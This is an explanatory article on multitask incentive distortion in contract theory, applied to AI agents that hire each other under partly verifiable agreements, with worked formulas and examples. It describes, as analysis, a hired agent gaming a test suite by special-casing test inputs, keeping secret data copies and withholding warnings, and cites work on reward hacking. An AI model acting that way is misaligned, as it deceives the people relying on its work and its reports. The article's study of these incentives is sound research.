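# Multitask incentive distortion when only some terms of an agreement are verifiable

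## Agreements in which only some terms can be checked

Multitask incentive distortion is a loss that can arise when an agreement has several terms and its enforcer can check only some of them. The party doing the work has limited time and attention, so it spends more of both on the terms that decide its pay and less on the rest. The idea belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between people with different interests. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave it its standard mathematical form in 1991, with employers and workers in mind. AI agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also make agreements with one another in which only some terms can be checked. Cryptography and special hardware can enforce some terms of such an agreement very precisely but cannot enforce others.

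Suppose a company's AI agent must move a customer database to a new system, and hires an AI agent from another firm to do the work by Friday. Three terms of their agreement are easy to check: the deadline, a test suite (a set of automated tests that the new database must pass), and the identity of the program that handles the data. The agreement also has three terms that are harder to check. The hired agent should take care with rare records, such as a customer with two billing addresses or a name in an alphabet that the old system stored badly. It should also keep no copies of the data and warn the other side of any problem it finds, including problems that no test would reveal.

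The party that wants the work done is the requester, and the party that does it is the provider. Economists call them the principal and the agent. These terms still apply when both parties are AI agents, though calling only one of them the agent is confusing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to a supervising AI agent that delegates subtasks to specialised ones. The specialised agents have information that the supervisor lacks and may report it selectively.

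Effort means any limited resource that the provider divides among the terms: attention, time, computation or money. A program does not get tired, but it does run on a budget, and a second pass over the rare records uses computation that its operator could save or spend on getting the tests to pass. Incentive strength, written α, is how much the provider's reward changes with measured performance on a term. In the simplest case

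payment = f + α × m,

where f is a fixed sum and m is the measurement. If the requester pays $100 plus $300 times the share of tests passed, then α is $300, and raising the pass rate from 90 to 100 per cent earns the provider another $30. Under a flat fee α is zero. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, uses the same formula and calls the slope "incentive intensity". For care with rare records α is zero whatever the requester would like to pay, because there is no measurement to multiply.

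### Verifiable, observable and unobservable terms

A term is verifiable if someone can show that it was fulfilled to whoever enforces the agreement, whether that is a court or a program. The Friday deadline is verifiable because a court or a program can check the timestamp on the delivery.

A term is observable but unverifiable if the other party can see how well it was met but cannot prove this to the enforcer. Care with rare records is one such term. A week after delivery, the requester may read the converted records and find that the provider forced every unusual address into the standard format, losing half of each one. The requester then has good grounds to call the work careless, but a payment program cannot evaluate whether work was careful. The complaint also proves little by itself, since a requester hoping for a refund could complain about good work too.

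A term is unobservable if even the other party cannot tell whether it was kept. For example, the delivered database is the same whether the provider deleted its working copy of the data or kept it. A promise to warn of problems is also mostly unobservable, because silence is equally consistent with finding no problem and with finding one and not mentioning it.

Whether a term is verifiable depends on who enforces it. A judge who hears two database experts might well conclude that the provider was careless, but a program that releases money on a fixed condition cannot evaluate expert testimony. Agreements between AI agents that rely on automatic enforcement may therefore have fewer verifiable terms than they would in court, although automatic enforcement of those terms is faster and more exact.

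A requester that observes careless work but cannot verify it to a third party can still hire someone else next time or warn others. Neither response is possible if the breach is a secret copy that the requester never discovers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how similar career concerns can make people work hard on a fixed wage, because good performance today raises what later employers will pay. More generally, according to *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory*, a contract that cannot enforce the desired behaviour directly has to work indirectly, through money, career prospects or the allocation of control and property rights.

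Some economists have questioned how firm the line between observable and verifiable is. Both parties know the truth about an observable term, so a contract could in principle require each of them to report it, and set the payments so that honest reports are in both parties' interest. If such schemes, called message games, worked, parties could contract on facts that no court can verify. Hart and John Moore replied in 1988 that message games cannot in general achieve the best outcome if the parties remain free to renegotiate later. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that some message games perform well only under very strong assumptions about what each side knows of the other's knowledge. In 2016 the Academy judged the theoretical debate unsettled and observed that real contracts do not contain such mechanisms. For most purposes, then, a term is unenforceable if the enforcer cannot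 verify it.

### Attestation, proofs and escrow

Three techniques matter for agreements between programs, and each lets an enforcer verify some facts about a distant computer. The descriptions here follow *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can support each other.

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which program is running in a protected part of a distant computer. The protection is meant to stop even that computer's operating system from reading or altering the computation, and anyone can check the signature. In the database example, the requester can use it to check that the agreed migration program produced the output.

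A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show that a computation was done correctly, and in the forms now in common use, checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. A provider with a proprietary conversion routine could prove that it ran the routine on every record while keeping the routine secret.

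In an escrow, a third party holds the requester's payment and releases it when a stated condition is met. In an automatic escrow, the third party is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly), and the machine-readable condition for payment is called the acceptance rule. A smart contract can read only data already on its blockchain, so a relay system called an oracle must supply outside information, such as a test result. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee which source the data came from, but not that the source was right.

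The requester in the example could combine these into one acceptance rule and pay only if the delivery arrived before Friday midnight, every test passed, and the attestation names the agreed program. The provider would then lose its whole fee if it missed any of the three, but would face no penalty under this agreement if it garbled the rare records, kept a copy, and stayed quiet about a fault.

### Displacement and how to recognise it

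Residual defection is bad performance on an unchecked term that would have occurred even if the requester had enforced nothing. Displacement is worse performance on an unchecked term caused by enforcing a checked one. The claim at issue is that displacement occurs, meaning that paying strictly on the deadline, the tests and the program's identity leads the provider to treat rare records, copies and warnings worse than it otherwise would have.

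Suppose the database contains 1,000 rare records, and the provider damages 40 of them under a flat fee and 100 under the strict acceptance rule. Residual defection is then 40 records and displacement is 100 − 40 = 60. An auditor who examines only the job done under the strict rule finds 100 damaged records but cannot tell how many belong to each category. The auditor would find the same 100 if the provider had also damaged 100 under the flat fee, in which case displacement would be zero. Displacement could also be negative, because a provider tracing the cause of a failed test may look closely at odd records it would otherwise have skipped, and so damage fewer of them.

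Showing displacement therefore requires comparing the same parties on the same task when payment depends on the check and when it does not. The provider should receive the test suite in both cases, since it also learns from the tests what the requester is looking for. The fee should stay about the same, so that the effect of the check is not mixed with the effect of more money. Whoever runs the comparison also needs to measure the unchecked term in a way that does not affect payment, for instance by planting rare records whose correct conversion is known in advance.

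It is hard to keep the parties the same when comparing contracts, because people who work under different contracts often differ in other ways. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore calls a randomised experiment the ideal. One of its examples is Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that changed from fixed wages to pay per piece. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the increase came from the average worker responding to the new incentive, and the rest came from selection, as more productive people chose to work there. Similarly, if damaged records became more common after an online market introduced escrow, the reason might be that escrow had attracted a different set of providers. AI agents are easier to compare than human workers in this respect, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same database many times under each payment rule.

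Displacement means that the benefit of a check is smaller than its effect on the checked terms suggests, and possibly negative where the unchecked terms matter more. But even a clear finding of displacement would not show that the requester should drop the check. If strict enforcement prevents a failed migration but leads to 60 damaged addresses, many requesters would accept that result.

Displacement is also easy to confuse with misdirection, in which effort follows a measure that differs from what the requester values, whether or not other effort falls. Suppose the provider's program recognises the inputs in the test suite and returns the expected answers only for those inputs. The tests pass, but the migration is poor. This happens because the provider is paid for passing the tests, which is different from migrating the database well, and not because anything has drawn effort away from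 the rare records. Misdirection can occur even in an agreement with a single term, where there is no other term to neglect.

The two ideas have separate origins in economics. Holmström and Milgrom analysed how effort moves between tasks. George Baker, in 1992, analysed contracts in which the requester's real objective cannot be measured, so the contract has to rely on a measure only imperfectly correlated with it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) cites both as foundations for a theory of reward hacking, in which some AI systems score well on a measure without doing what their designers intended. The two problems can occur together, since computation used to fool the tests is not available for rare records, but they need different fixes. Hidden tests that the provider cannot recognise would reduce the misdirection in the example. They would not give the provider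 any reason to work on the terms that no test covers, and if the new tests are harder to pass, they may leave it with less effort for those terms.

Management scholars knew of both problems well before economists modelled them. Steven Kerr described them informally in his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which the Academy cites as an early and influential discussion. The essay was still in wide circulation twenty years later, when Kerr (1995) updated it under the same title. It starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The pretence resembles misdirection, and the neglect of other activities resembles displacement. However, Kerr's observation does not separate displacement from residual defection. When a manager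 rewards A and gets little B, the reward may have driven B out, or people may not have done B even without it.

Rewarding one thing while hoping for another is sometimes reasonable. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks inconsistent can be a sensible response under some conditions. The requester in the database example may face a milder version of this problem. It wants the provider to finish the migration by Friday and to stop and ask whenever a record looks strange, but it can write only the deadline into an acceptance rule.

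## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

Contract theory in the 1980s had trouble explaining ordinary wages. Its standard models treated a job as a single task and implied that an employer with a good measure of output should tie pay to it. Yet most employees earn a fixed wage, and incentives are much weaker inside firms than in markets. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained these weak incentives by modelling a provider with several tasks. One of their opening examples is the dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage was better than pay based on the few results a test can measure. Both predictions can be right, because rewarding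 one task makes the provider work more and also shifts its attention away from other tasks.

### The provider's choice

The provider chooses how much effort to put into each task, and t = (t1, …, tn) lists the amounts. In the database migration, t1 could be the computation the hired agent spends on passing the tests, and t2 the computation it spends on rare records. The provider bears a private cost C(t), and the requester receives a benefit B(t). Each additional unit of effort adds more cost than the one before it (C is strictly convex) and less benefit (B is strictly concave).

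The requester sees only measurements, each of which equals the effort on one task plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². For example, a test suite that samples records at random has such an error because the sample may miss a careless provider's mistakes. If a task has no usable measurement, its error variance is infinite. Pay is linear in the measurements, as in the formula f + α × m, with a separate α for each measurement.

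*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains how he and Milgrom came to use linear pay, which looks like an arbitrary simplification. James Mirrlees had shown that, in a one-task model with normally distributed errors, a requester can get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome by paying a flat sum and imposing a very harsh penalty for extremely bad results. Such results are overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a provider that works hard almost never suffers the penalty. Nobody writes contracts like this, partly because a provider can game a threshold. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target will push sales into next month once she has met the target or can no longer reach it. Under linear pay, the next sale is always worth the same to her. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that if the provider can adjust its effort continuously and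 watch its results accumulate, the best contract is linear in the final total and the provider works at a constant rate. They considered the model most suitable for piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and acknowledged applying it more broadly. Their formulas do not apply directly to an acceptance rule that pays everything or nothing, because such a rule is not linear.

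Random error makes pay uncertain, and the provider may dislike uncertainty. The number r measures this dislike, or risk aversion. The provider's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that it would accept in place of its uncertain position. With one measured task it is

f + α·t1 − C(t) − ½rα²σ²,

which is expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a charge for risk. Take the fee of $100 plus $300 times the share of tests passed, and suppose that luck moves the share by a standard deviation of 0.2. The provider's pay then has a standard deviation of $60. If r is 0.01 per dollar, the charge for risk is ½ × 0.01 × 60² = $18, so a provider that expects to pass 90 per cent of the tests values its expected $370 at $352, before counting the cost of its effort. Doubling α would quadruple the charge.

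The requester is indifferent to risk and expects to keep B(t) − f − α·t1. Adding the two positions gives the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The fixed sum f cancels out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Both parties therefore gain from choosing the α that maximizes the joint surplus, and they can bargain over f separately.

They cannot choose the efforts, however, because the provider does that after seeing the contract. It adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

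αi = Ci(t) for every task i,

where Ci is the marginal cost of task i, the cost of one more unit of effort on it. The condition holds for tasks that receive some effort. For an unmeasured task α is zero, so the provider works on it only up to the point where further effort would start to cost it something.

*Moral Hazard* (Acemoglu, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, states that if effort on the unmeasured task always has a positive marginal cost, the provider puts no effort into it, and no reward on the other task can change that. Holmström and Milgrom assume instead that people get some pleasure from work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it, so the marginal cost of the unmeasured task starts out negative. Models with one task usually ignore this willing effort because it does not change the best contract. It can matter a great deal when there are several tasks, because rewarding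 one can reduce the effort people willingly put into another.

### Substitutes and complements in cost

Suppose the requester can measure task 1 and cannot measure task 2 at all. If the provider puts some effort into both, the best incentive on task 1 is

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)].

B1 and B2 are the requester's benefits from one more unit of effort on task 1 and task 2. C11 is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises as the provider does more of it, and C22 is the same rate for task 2. C12 is the rate at which the marginal cost of one task changes as the provider does more of the other. σ² is now the variance in the measurement of task 1.

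The numerator is the net value of one more unit of effort on the measured task. That unit is worth B1 to the requester, but it also raises the marginal cost of task 2 by C12. The provider then cuts effort on task 2 by C12/C22 units, which brings that marginal cost back to zero, and the requester loses B2 on each unit cut. The provider saves almost nothing from the cut, because it was already working on task 2 up to the point where a little more or less effort made no difference to it, so the requester's whole loss counts against the incentive.

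In the denominator, rσ² determines the risk premium the provider requires for a given α. The bracket next to it is how much α must rise to get one more unit of effort on task 1. When this amount is large, the provider responds weakly to incentives, and the parties would have to accept a lot of risk for little extra work. C12, which links the two tasks, enters the bracket as a square, so whether it is positive or negative, it makes the provider more responsive than with task 1 alone.

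The sign of C12 determines how paying for task 1 affects effort on task 2, the unmeasured task. If C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes in cost, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other costlier. Paying for task 1 then reduces effort on task 2, and the best α is lower than it would be if task 2 did not exist. If C12 is negative, the tasks are complements, and more effort on one makes effort on the other less costly. Paying for task 1 then increases effort on task 2 as well, which is a reason to pay more for task 1. If C12 is zero, the formula reduces to B1 / (1 + rσ²C11), and the requester can set the incentive as though the provider had only task 1.

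Holmström and Milgrom point out that the formula includes how tasks interact in the provider's cost, but not how they interact in the requester's benefit. A requester may have little use for a database without both passing tests and careful records. Even so, whether strict payment for tests harms the records depends on whether work on the tests raises or lowers the provider's cost of taking care. Tests and care are substitutes if they use the same limited computation, and complements if tracing a failed test takes the provider through the odd records anyway.

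Misdirection can also lower the best α, so a low α is not evidence of substitutes. In Holmström's example, the measure is t1 + t2, but the requester values only t1, and t2 is effort spent manipulating the measure. Suppose the costs are ½t1² + ½t2², so that C12 is zero and neither activity raises the marginal cost of the other. The provider then sets both efforts equal to α, and the joint surplus is α − α². It is largest at α = ½, because half the effort goes into manipulation, whereas a measure of t1 alone would justify an α of 1.

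### A worked example

Let the provider's cost be

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + γt1t2 − (t1 + t2).

The squared terms make each task more tiring as effort on it grows, or more expensive if the provider is a program. The last term gives the first units of effort a negative cost, which represents effort the provider supplies willingly. The number γ equals C12, so the tasks are substitutes when γ is positive and complements when it is negative. The requester's benefit is B = t1 + p·t2, where p is the value of a unit of care relative to a unit of work on the tests. We assume t1 is measured without noise, which keeps risk out of the example.

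The provider's conditions are t1 + γt2 − 1 = α for the tests and t2 + γt1 − 1 = 0 for care. Solving them gives t1 = (1 − γ + α)/(1 − γ²) and t2 = 1 − γt1, as long as neither is negative. With γ = 0.5 and p = 2, three levels of incentive produce these results:

| Incentive α | Effort on tests t1 | Effort on care t2 | Benefit B | Cost C | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
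| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The incentive triples effort on the tests but does not change the requester's total benefit, because each extra unit of effort on the tests removes half a unit of care, and care is worth twice as much. A requester who looked only at the tests would miss this. The provider works harder without adding any benefit, so the best incentive is zero. This agrees with the formula, which without noise reduces to α = 1 − pγ, and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

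The flat fee is the best contract available here, but it is far from ideal. If the requester could dictate both efforts, the surplus would reach its maximum of 4.67 with 0.67 units of effort on the tests and 2.67 on care. Under the flat fee, care is already 2 units below that level, and this shortfall is residual defection. Raising α to 1 removes the remaining 0.67 units of care, and this additional loss is displacement.

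With p = 1, care is worth no more than work on the tests, and the best α rises to 0.5. The surplus is 2.00 with no incentive, 2.17 at the best α and 2.00 at α = 1. An α of 0.5 still halves the effort on care, but the parties do better by accepting this displacement. Noise would lower the best α further. With rσ² = 1, the formula gives 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29.

The best incentive can also be negative. If p is 2.5, the formula gives −0.25, so the requester should pay less when more tests pass. This negative incentive raises the surplus only slightly, from 3.00 to 3.04, and doesn't work if the provider can deliberately fail tests at no cost. Holmström and Milgrom observe that in such cases zero is the best workable incentive, even for a useful task with a perfectly reliable measure.

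When γ is zero, the provider puts one unit of effort into care whatever α is, so the requester can pay the full value of the tests, α = 1, without harming the rare records. When γ is −0.5 and p is 1, the tasks help each other and the best α is 1.5, which is more than work on the tests is worth by itself. Compared with a flat fee, this α raises effort on the tests from 2 to 4 and on care from 2 to 3, and the joint surplus grows from 6.0 to 7.5.

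The advice reverses if the provider does no work willingly. In the first case, with γ = 0.5 and p = 2, deleting −(t1 + t2) from the cost means that the provider does no careful work under any α, so there is none to displace. The requester might as well pay the full value of the tests, and the best α rises from 0 to 1. The surplus is then only 0.5, compared with 2.67 when the provider takes some care unpaid. If the tasks were complements, this deletion would matter less, because work on the tests would itself make some care worthwhile to the provider.

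The example has explicit answers because its cost is quadratic, so the second derivatives C11, C12 and C22 are constants. For other cost functions the formula still holds at the best contract, but the second derivatives depend on the efforts and therefore on α itself. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, note that the classical models owe their explicit solutions to quadratic costs, normally distributed noise and linear pay. They propose a numerical method for cases where these assumptions fail, including contracts with several tasks and different amounts of noise in each.

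### The home contractor

In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom were surprised by how rarely home remodelling contracts reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. The parties could easily write such a clause, since similar ones are common in commercial construction. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardised, which lets a commercial buyer specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner cannot. They mention another plausible explanation in a footnote, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and the changes would nullify a deadline. If standardised commercial projects also change less along the way, both explanations predict the same pattern, so comparing homes with offices cannot show which is right.

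Let t1 be the contractor's attention to punctuality, which the owner can measure, perhaps with some error. Let t2 be attention to everything else the owner wants and cannot measure, such as courtesy, care over details and helpful advice. (The original paper numbers them the other way round.) Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract pays a fixed sum and has no incentive for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk at all. It depends on these assumptions:

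- Punctuality and care are perfect substitutes in cost. The contractor's cost depends only on the total t1 + t2, so an hour is equally tiring whichever way the contractor spends it.
- The contractor works willingly up to some total t̄, which is greater than zero. At t̄ the marginal cost of effort is zero, and beyond it further work is unpleasant.
- The job is worth nothing to the owner without care. B is zero whenever t2 is zero, however punctual the contractor is. Otherwise more of either kind of attention makes the job more valuable.

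The proof compares a flat fee with positive and negative incentives. Under a flat fee, α = 0, the contractor works a total of t̄ and is indifferent about how to divide it, so the owner can ask for the division that suits the job best. That division yields a benefit B* > 0. Because the contractor's pay does not vary, there is no deduction for risk, and the joint surplus is B* − C(t̄).

Now suppose α is positive, however small. The contractor earns more for an hour on punctuality than for an hour on care, which earns nothing, and both hours have the same cost, so the contractor puts every hour into punctuality. With no care, the benefit is zero and the surplus is 0 − C(t1) − ½rα²σ². No level of effort has a lower cost than t̄, so this surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is less than the flat fee achieves.

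A negative α punishes punctuality, so the contractor ignores punctuality and spends at most t̄ on care. The owner could have asked for the same division under a flat fee, and might have preferred a different one. A negative incentive therefore cannot beat the flat fee either.

Even when r is zero and the surplus includes no charge for risk, a positive incentive is worse than none because it destroys the benefit B*. In the one-task model, the requester can in effect sell a risk-neutral provider the whole result for a fixed price, and the provider then chooses the ideal effort because it keeps everything it produces. The homeowner cannot do this because there is no measure of the value of careful work on which to base the payment.

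### What makes the best incentive exactly zero

The worked example shows that the best incentive is weaker if the tasks are ordinary substitutes, the worker puts in some effort willingly, and the unmeasured task is valuable. Proposition 1 guarantees that a flat fee is best, but it requires the stronger assumptions that the tasks are perfect substitutes and that the job is worthless without care.

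In the worked example with γ between 0 and 1, care falls gradually as α rises and reaches zero when α reaches (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 1 when γ is 0.5, and 0.11 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes and the cost depends only on total effort, as it does for the home contractor. The threshold is then zero, so even the smallest reward for punctuality removes all care.

But losing all care makes the work worthless only if care is essential. If γ is still 1 and the benefit is t1 + p·t2, punctual work has some value even without care. For p above 1, the owner asks for care alone under a flat fee, and the joint surplus is p + ½. The best positive incentive, α = 1, produces only punctuality and a surplus of 2. The flat fee is therefore better when p is above 1.5, and the full incentive is better when p is below 1.5. So under perfect substitutes, the best contract may have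 no incentive or a strong one, depending on the value of care.

The best incentive need not be zero even when care is essential. Suppose γ is again 0.5 and the benefit is t1 × t2, so that the job is worthless if either kind of effort is missing. The best α is then about 0.14. A small reward for punctuality reduces care without eliminating it, and the extra punctuality is worth the loss. In a footnote to a related result about employees and independent contractors, Holmström and Milgrom similarly acknowledge that with a general quadratic cost, the employee's incentive would not necessarily be zero, though it would still be smaller than the contractor's.

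In the proposition, willing effort has a different role, which is to make the flat fee worth having. Without it, the home contractor would do nothing for a fixed sum, a reward for punctuality would produce prompt but worthless work, and the parties would have no reason to sign any contract. The proof also assumes that the contractor divides the willing hours as the owner asks. The contractor loses nothing by doing so if punctuality and care are exactly equally pleasant, but someone who finds careful finishing slightly more tedious than hurrying would have a reason to depart from the owner's instructions even under a flat fee.

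The complete lack of a measure of care also matters. Holmström's lecture shows that, when the tasks are perfect substitutes, a homeowner with even a poor measure of care, such as the number of later complaints, could reward both at the same rate. The contractor would again be indifferent about how to divide the time and would follow the owner's wishes. The rate would have to be low, though, because the poor measure of care exposes the contractor to risk. As the measure gets worse, the rate falls, and it reaches zero when there is no information about care.

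Some later work on AI systems assumes from the start that tasks compete for effort. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, an AI agent divides a fixed budget among several dimensions of quality, each of which depends only on the effort put into it. The agent always uses the whole budget, so more effort on one dimension leaves less for the others, and complements cannot occur. Willing effort appears as the weight the agent gives to the requester's own objective. In the model, the agent would divide the budget exactly as the requester wishes if the evaluation carried no reward. Residual defection is therefore zero by construction, and all neglect of unchecked dimensions counts as displacement. The paper defends the fixed budget by arguing that computation is always finite, but a finite budget forces a choice between passing tests and checking rare records only when the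 agent would otherwise use more than it has. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) is closer to the 1991 model in this respect, comparing both substitutes and complements to how the dimensions of an AI system's output interact.

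## Why a perfect check does not remove the problem

Measurements of human work usually contain error, and much of incentive theory deals with the risk that this error creates. Cryptographic proofs are close to noiseless. When a provider submits a valid zero-knowledge proof that the agreed tests passed, the chance that they actually failed is negligible. The error variance σ² in the formula for the best incentive is then zero, which leaves

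α = B1 − B2·C12/C22.

The subtracted part, which accounts for lost care, does not depend on σ². An exact check therefore removes the adjustment for risk, but the two tasks still compete for effort as before.

A more exact check can reduce effort on care, because noise is one reason to keep the incentive low. In the worked example with γ = 0.5 and p = 1, going from rσ² = 1 to no noise raises the best α from about 0.29 to 0.5, and effort on care falls from 0.48 units to 0.33. The joint surplus still rises from 2.10 to 2.17, even though the rare records get less attention. With p = 2, the best α is zero with or without noise, so removing the noise does not raise the surplus.

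### Requirements instead of rewards

In a footnote to their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom observe that a requester who can measure an activity without error can set it at any level "costlessly". The requester sets α equal to the provider's marginal cost at the desired level and adjusts the fixed sum f so that the provider still accepts. The requester pays nothing for risk, but the activity still takes effort, and the provider still adjusts what it does on other tasks.

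An acceptance rule usually works as a requirement and not as a price per unit. Suppose the provider receives its fee if t1 ≥ k and loses it otherwise, where k is the required effort on the tests. The provider's choice is easy to derive. Its cost in the worked example, with γ = 0.5, is

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − (t1 + t2).

A provider that complies looks for the cheapest way to do so. Nobody pays for care, so it takes care only until another unit would start to cost it something, which happens where t2 + ½t1 − 1 = 0. If the requirement demands at least as much as the provider would have done anyway, t1 equals k, and therefore

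t2 = 1 − k/2.

Care stops at zero once k reaches 2. Three levels of the requirement give these results:

| Requirement k | Effort on care t2 | Marginal cost of work on the tests | Extra cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.67 |

The efforts are the same as under linear incentives of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the marginal costs in the table equal those incentives. With an exact check, a price and a requirement can obtain the same work on the tests, and in this example they reduce care by the same amount.

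The provider puts 0.67 units into the tests without any requirement, so a k of 0.67 or less displaces nothing. If the hired agent would have delivered the database on Wednesday, a Friday deadline takes no computation away from the rare records, however strictly the escrow enforces it. A rule that the provider must run a particular program also takes none away if the provider would have run it anyway and can easily attest to it. The number of strictly enforced terms in an agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much displacement to expect.

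Once the penalty is large enough to make the provider comply, increasing it has no further effect. Meeting a requirement of 1.33 costs the provider 0.17 more than ignoring it. With a penalty of 0.1, the provider ignores the requirement and continues to put 0.67 units into each task. With a penalty of 0.2, it complies and care drops to 0.33. Raising the penalty to 20 leaves care at 0.33, because the provider already complies and gains nothing by exceeding the requirement. In an automatic escrow the penalty is the lost fee, so a fee comfortably above the extra cost of complying is enough to secure compliance.

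Stronger enforcement therefore does not always divert more effort. It does under linear pay, where it means a higher price for each unit. Under a requirement, it does so only until the provider starts to comply. Beyond that point, the amount of diverted effort depends on how demanding the requirement is. With p = 1, the joint surplus is highest at k = 1.33, so some diversion is worth accepting. With p = 2, every requirement above 0.67 lowers the surplus.

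This result assumes that the provider controls exactly what the check measures. A proof can establish whether the tests passed, but the provider may not know in advance how much work will make them pass. Suppose the result equals t1 plus luck, where luck is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the provider must achieve a result of at least 1.33. With a penalty of 0.5, the provider puts 1.33 units of effort into the tests and 0.33 into care, and passes half the time. With a penalty of 0.75, it puts 1.67 into the tests and 0.17 into care, and passes five times out of six. With a penalty of 0.875, it puts 1.83 into the tests and 0.08 into care, and always passes. Larger penalties have no further effect. So when results depend partly on luck, a harsher penalty does divert effort from care up to a point, because the provider puts extra work into the tests as a safety margin.

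A requirement can also succeed where a linear reward fails. In the model of the home contractor, any reward for punctuality, however small, removes all care. A requirement need not, because the contractor earns nothing for punctuality beyond k. Suppose the contractor willingly works 40 hours and the owner would like 10 of them to go into finishing on time. A deadline that takes exactly 10 hours of attention to meet leaves 30 for care, which is the split the owner would have asked for under a flat fee. A deadline that takes 25 hours leaves 15, and one that takes 40 leaves none. The case against incentives in Proposition 1 therefore applies to paying by the day but does not rule out a modest fixed deadline, provided that the contractor can tell how much attention the deadline will take.

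Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of incentive theory, treats the provider's tendency to stop at the threshold as a weakness of contracts that set one. This is a loss when there is only one task, but it is useful when an unchecked task competes for the same effort.

### Noise and misdirection

A proof that every test passed establishes the test results exactly, but it is only indirect evidence about the migration. Misdirection is the gap between passing the tests and migrating correctly, and measuring the tests more precisely does not narrow it.

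In George Baker's 1992 model, as Holmström and Milgrom explain it, the provider acts differently in different circumstances, but the requester cannot tell from the measure which circumstances applied. The same action in two circumstances then amounts to two tasks that the measure does not distinguish. In the database example, the hired agent may notice that some records belong to active customers and others to accounts closed years ago. If the tests count both equally, the agent earns most by working on whichever records pass most easily. Baker found that the best incentives in such cases are weaker than the standard theory implied.

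Noise and misdirection can lead to identical contracts. Suppose a provider has one task, with work worth 1 per unit and a cost of ½t². If rσ² is 1, the best incentive is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. It is also ½ in Holmström's example where the measure adds genuine work and manipulation together, although that example has no noise. Holmström and Milgrom make the general point in another footnote, that with a suitable cost of manipulation, a biased measure produces the same incentives as a noisy one. But removing the noise raises the best incentive in the one-task case from ½ to 1, while a cryptographic proof of the manipulated total would leave the incentive in Holmström's example at ½.

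Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described a performance measure by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. Suppose a provider puts efforts t1 and t2 into two tasks. The requester's benefit is v1t1 + v2t2, where v1 and v2 are the values of a unit of effort on each task. The measurement is w1t1 + w2t2 plus a random error, where w1 and w2 are the weights it gives to those efforts. The provider's cost is ½t1² + ½t2², so effort on one task does not raise the cost of effort on the other. If the provider is paid α per unit of measured performance, it chooses t1 = αw1 and t2 = αw2, so α changes its total effort but not how it divides that effort between the tasks.

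The pairs (v1, v2) and (w1, w2) can be drawn as two arrows. If the arrows point in the same direction, the measure rewards the tasks in the proportions that the requester values. The angle θ between them expresses the misalignment, and its cosine is

cos θ = (v1w1 + v2w2) / [√(v1² + v2²) · √(w1² + w2²)].

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Paying on the measure achieves nothing when the cosine is 0. The lengths of the arrows do not matter. If the requester reports test results in units half as large, every score doubles, and halving α restores the original contract.

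Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie had solved a more general version of this model in 1994, with several measures as well as several tasks. They used the word congruity for how well a measure fits the requester's objective. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits their formula for the surplus into factors. The best contract secures this share of the surplus that the parties could reach if the requester could dictate both efforts:

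cos²θ × 1 / [1 + rσ²/(w1² + w2²)].

A perfect check makes σ² zero and raises the second factor to 1. The first factor, cos²θ, does not change, so the product cannot exceed cos²θ however precise the check is. Baker's index is cos θ, which ranks measures in the same order as cos²θ as long as the cosine is not negative. Budde squares the cosine because the square equals the share of the surplus.

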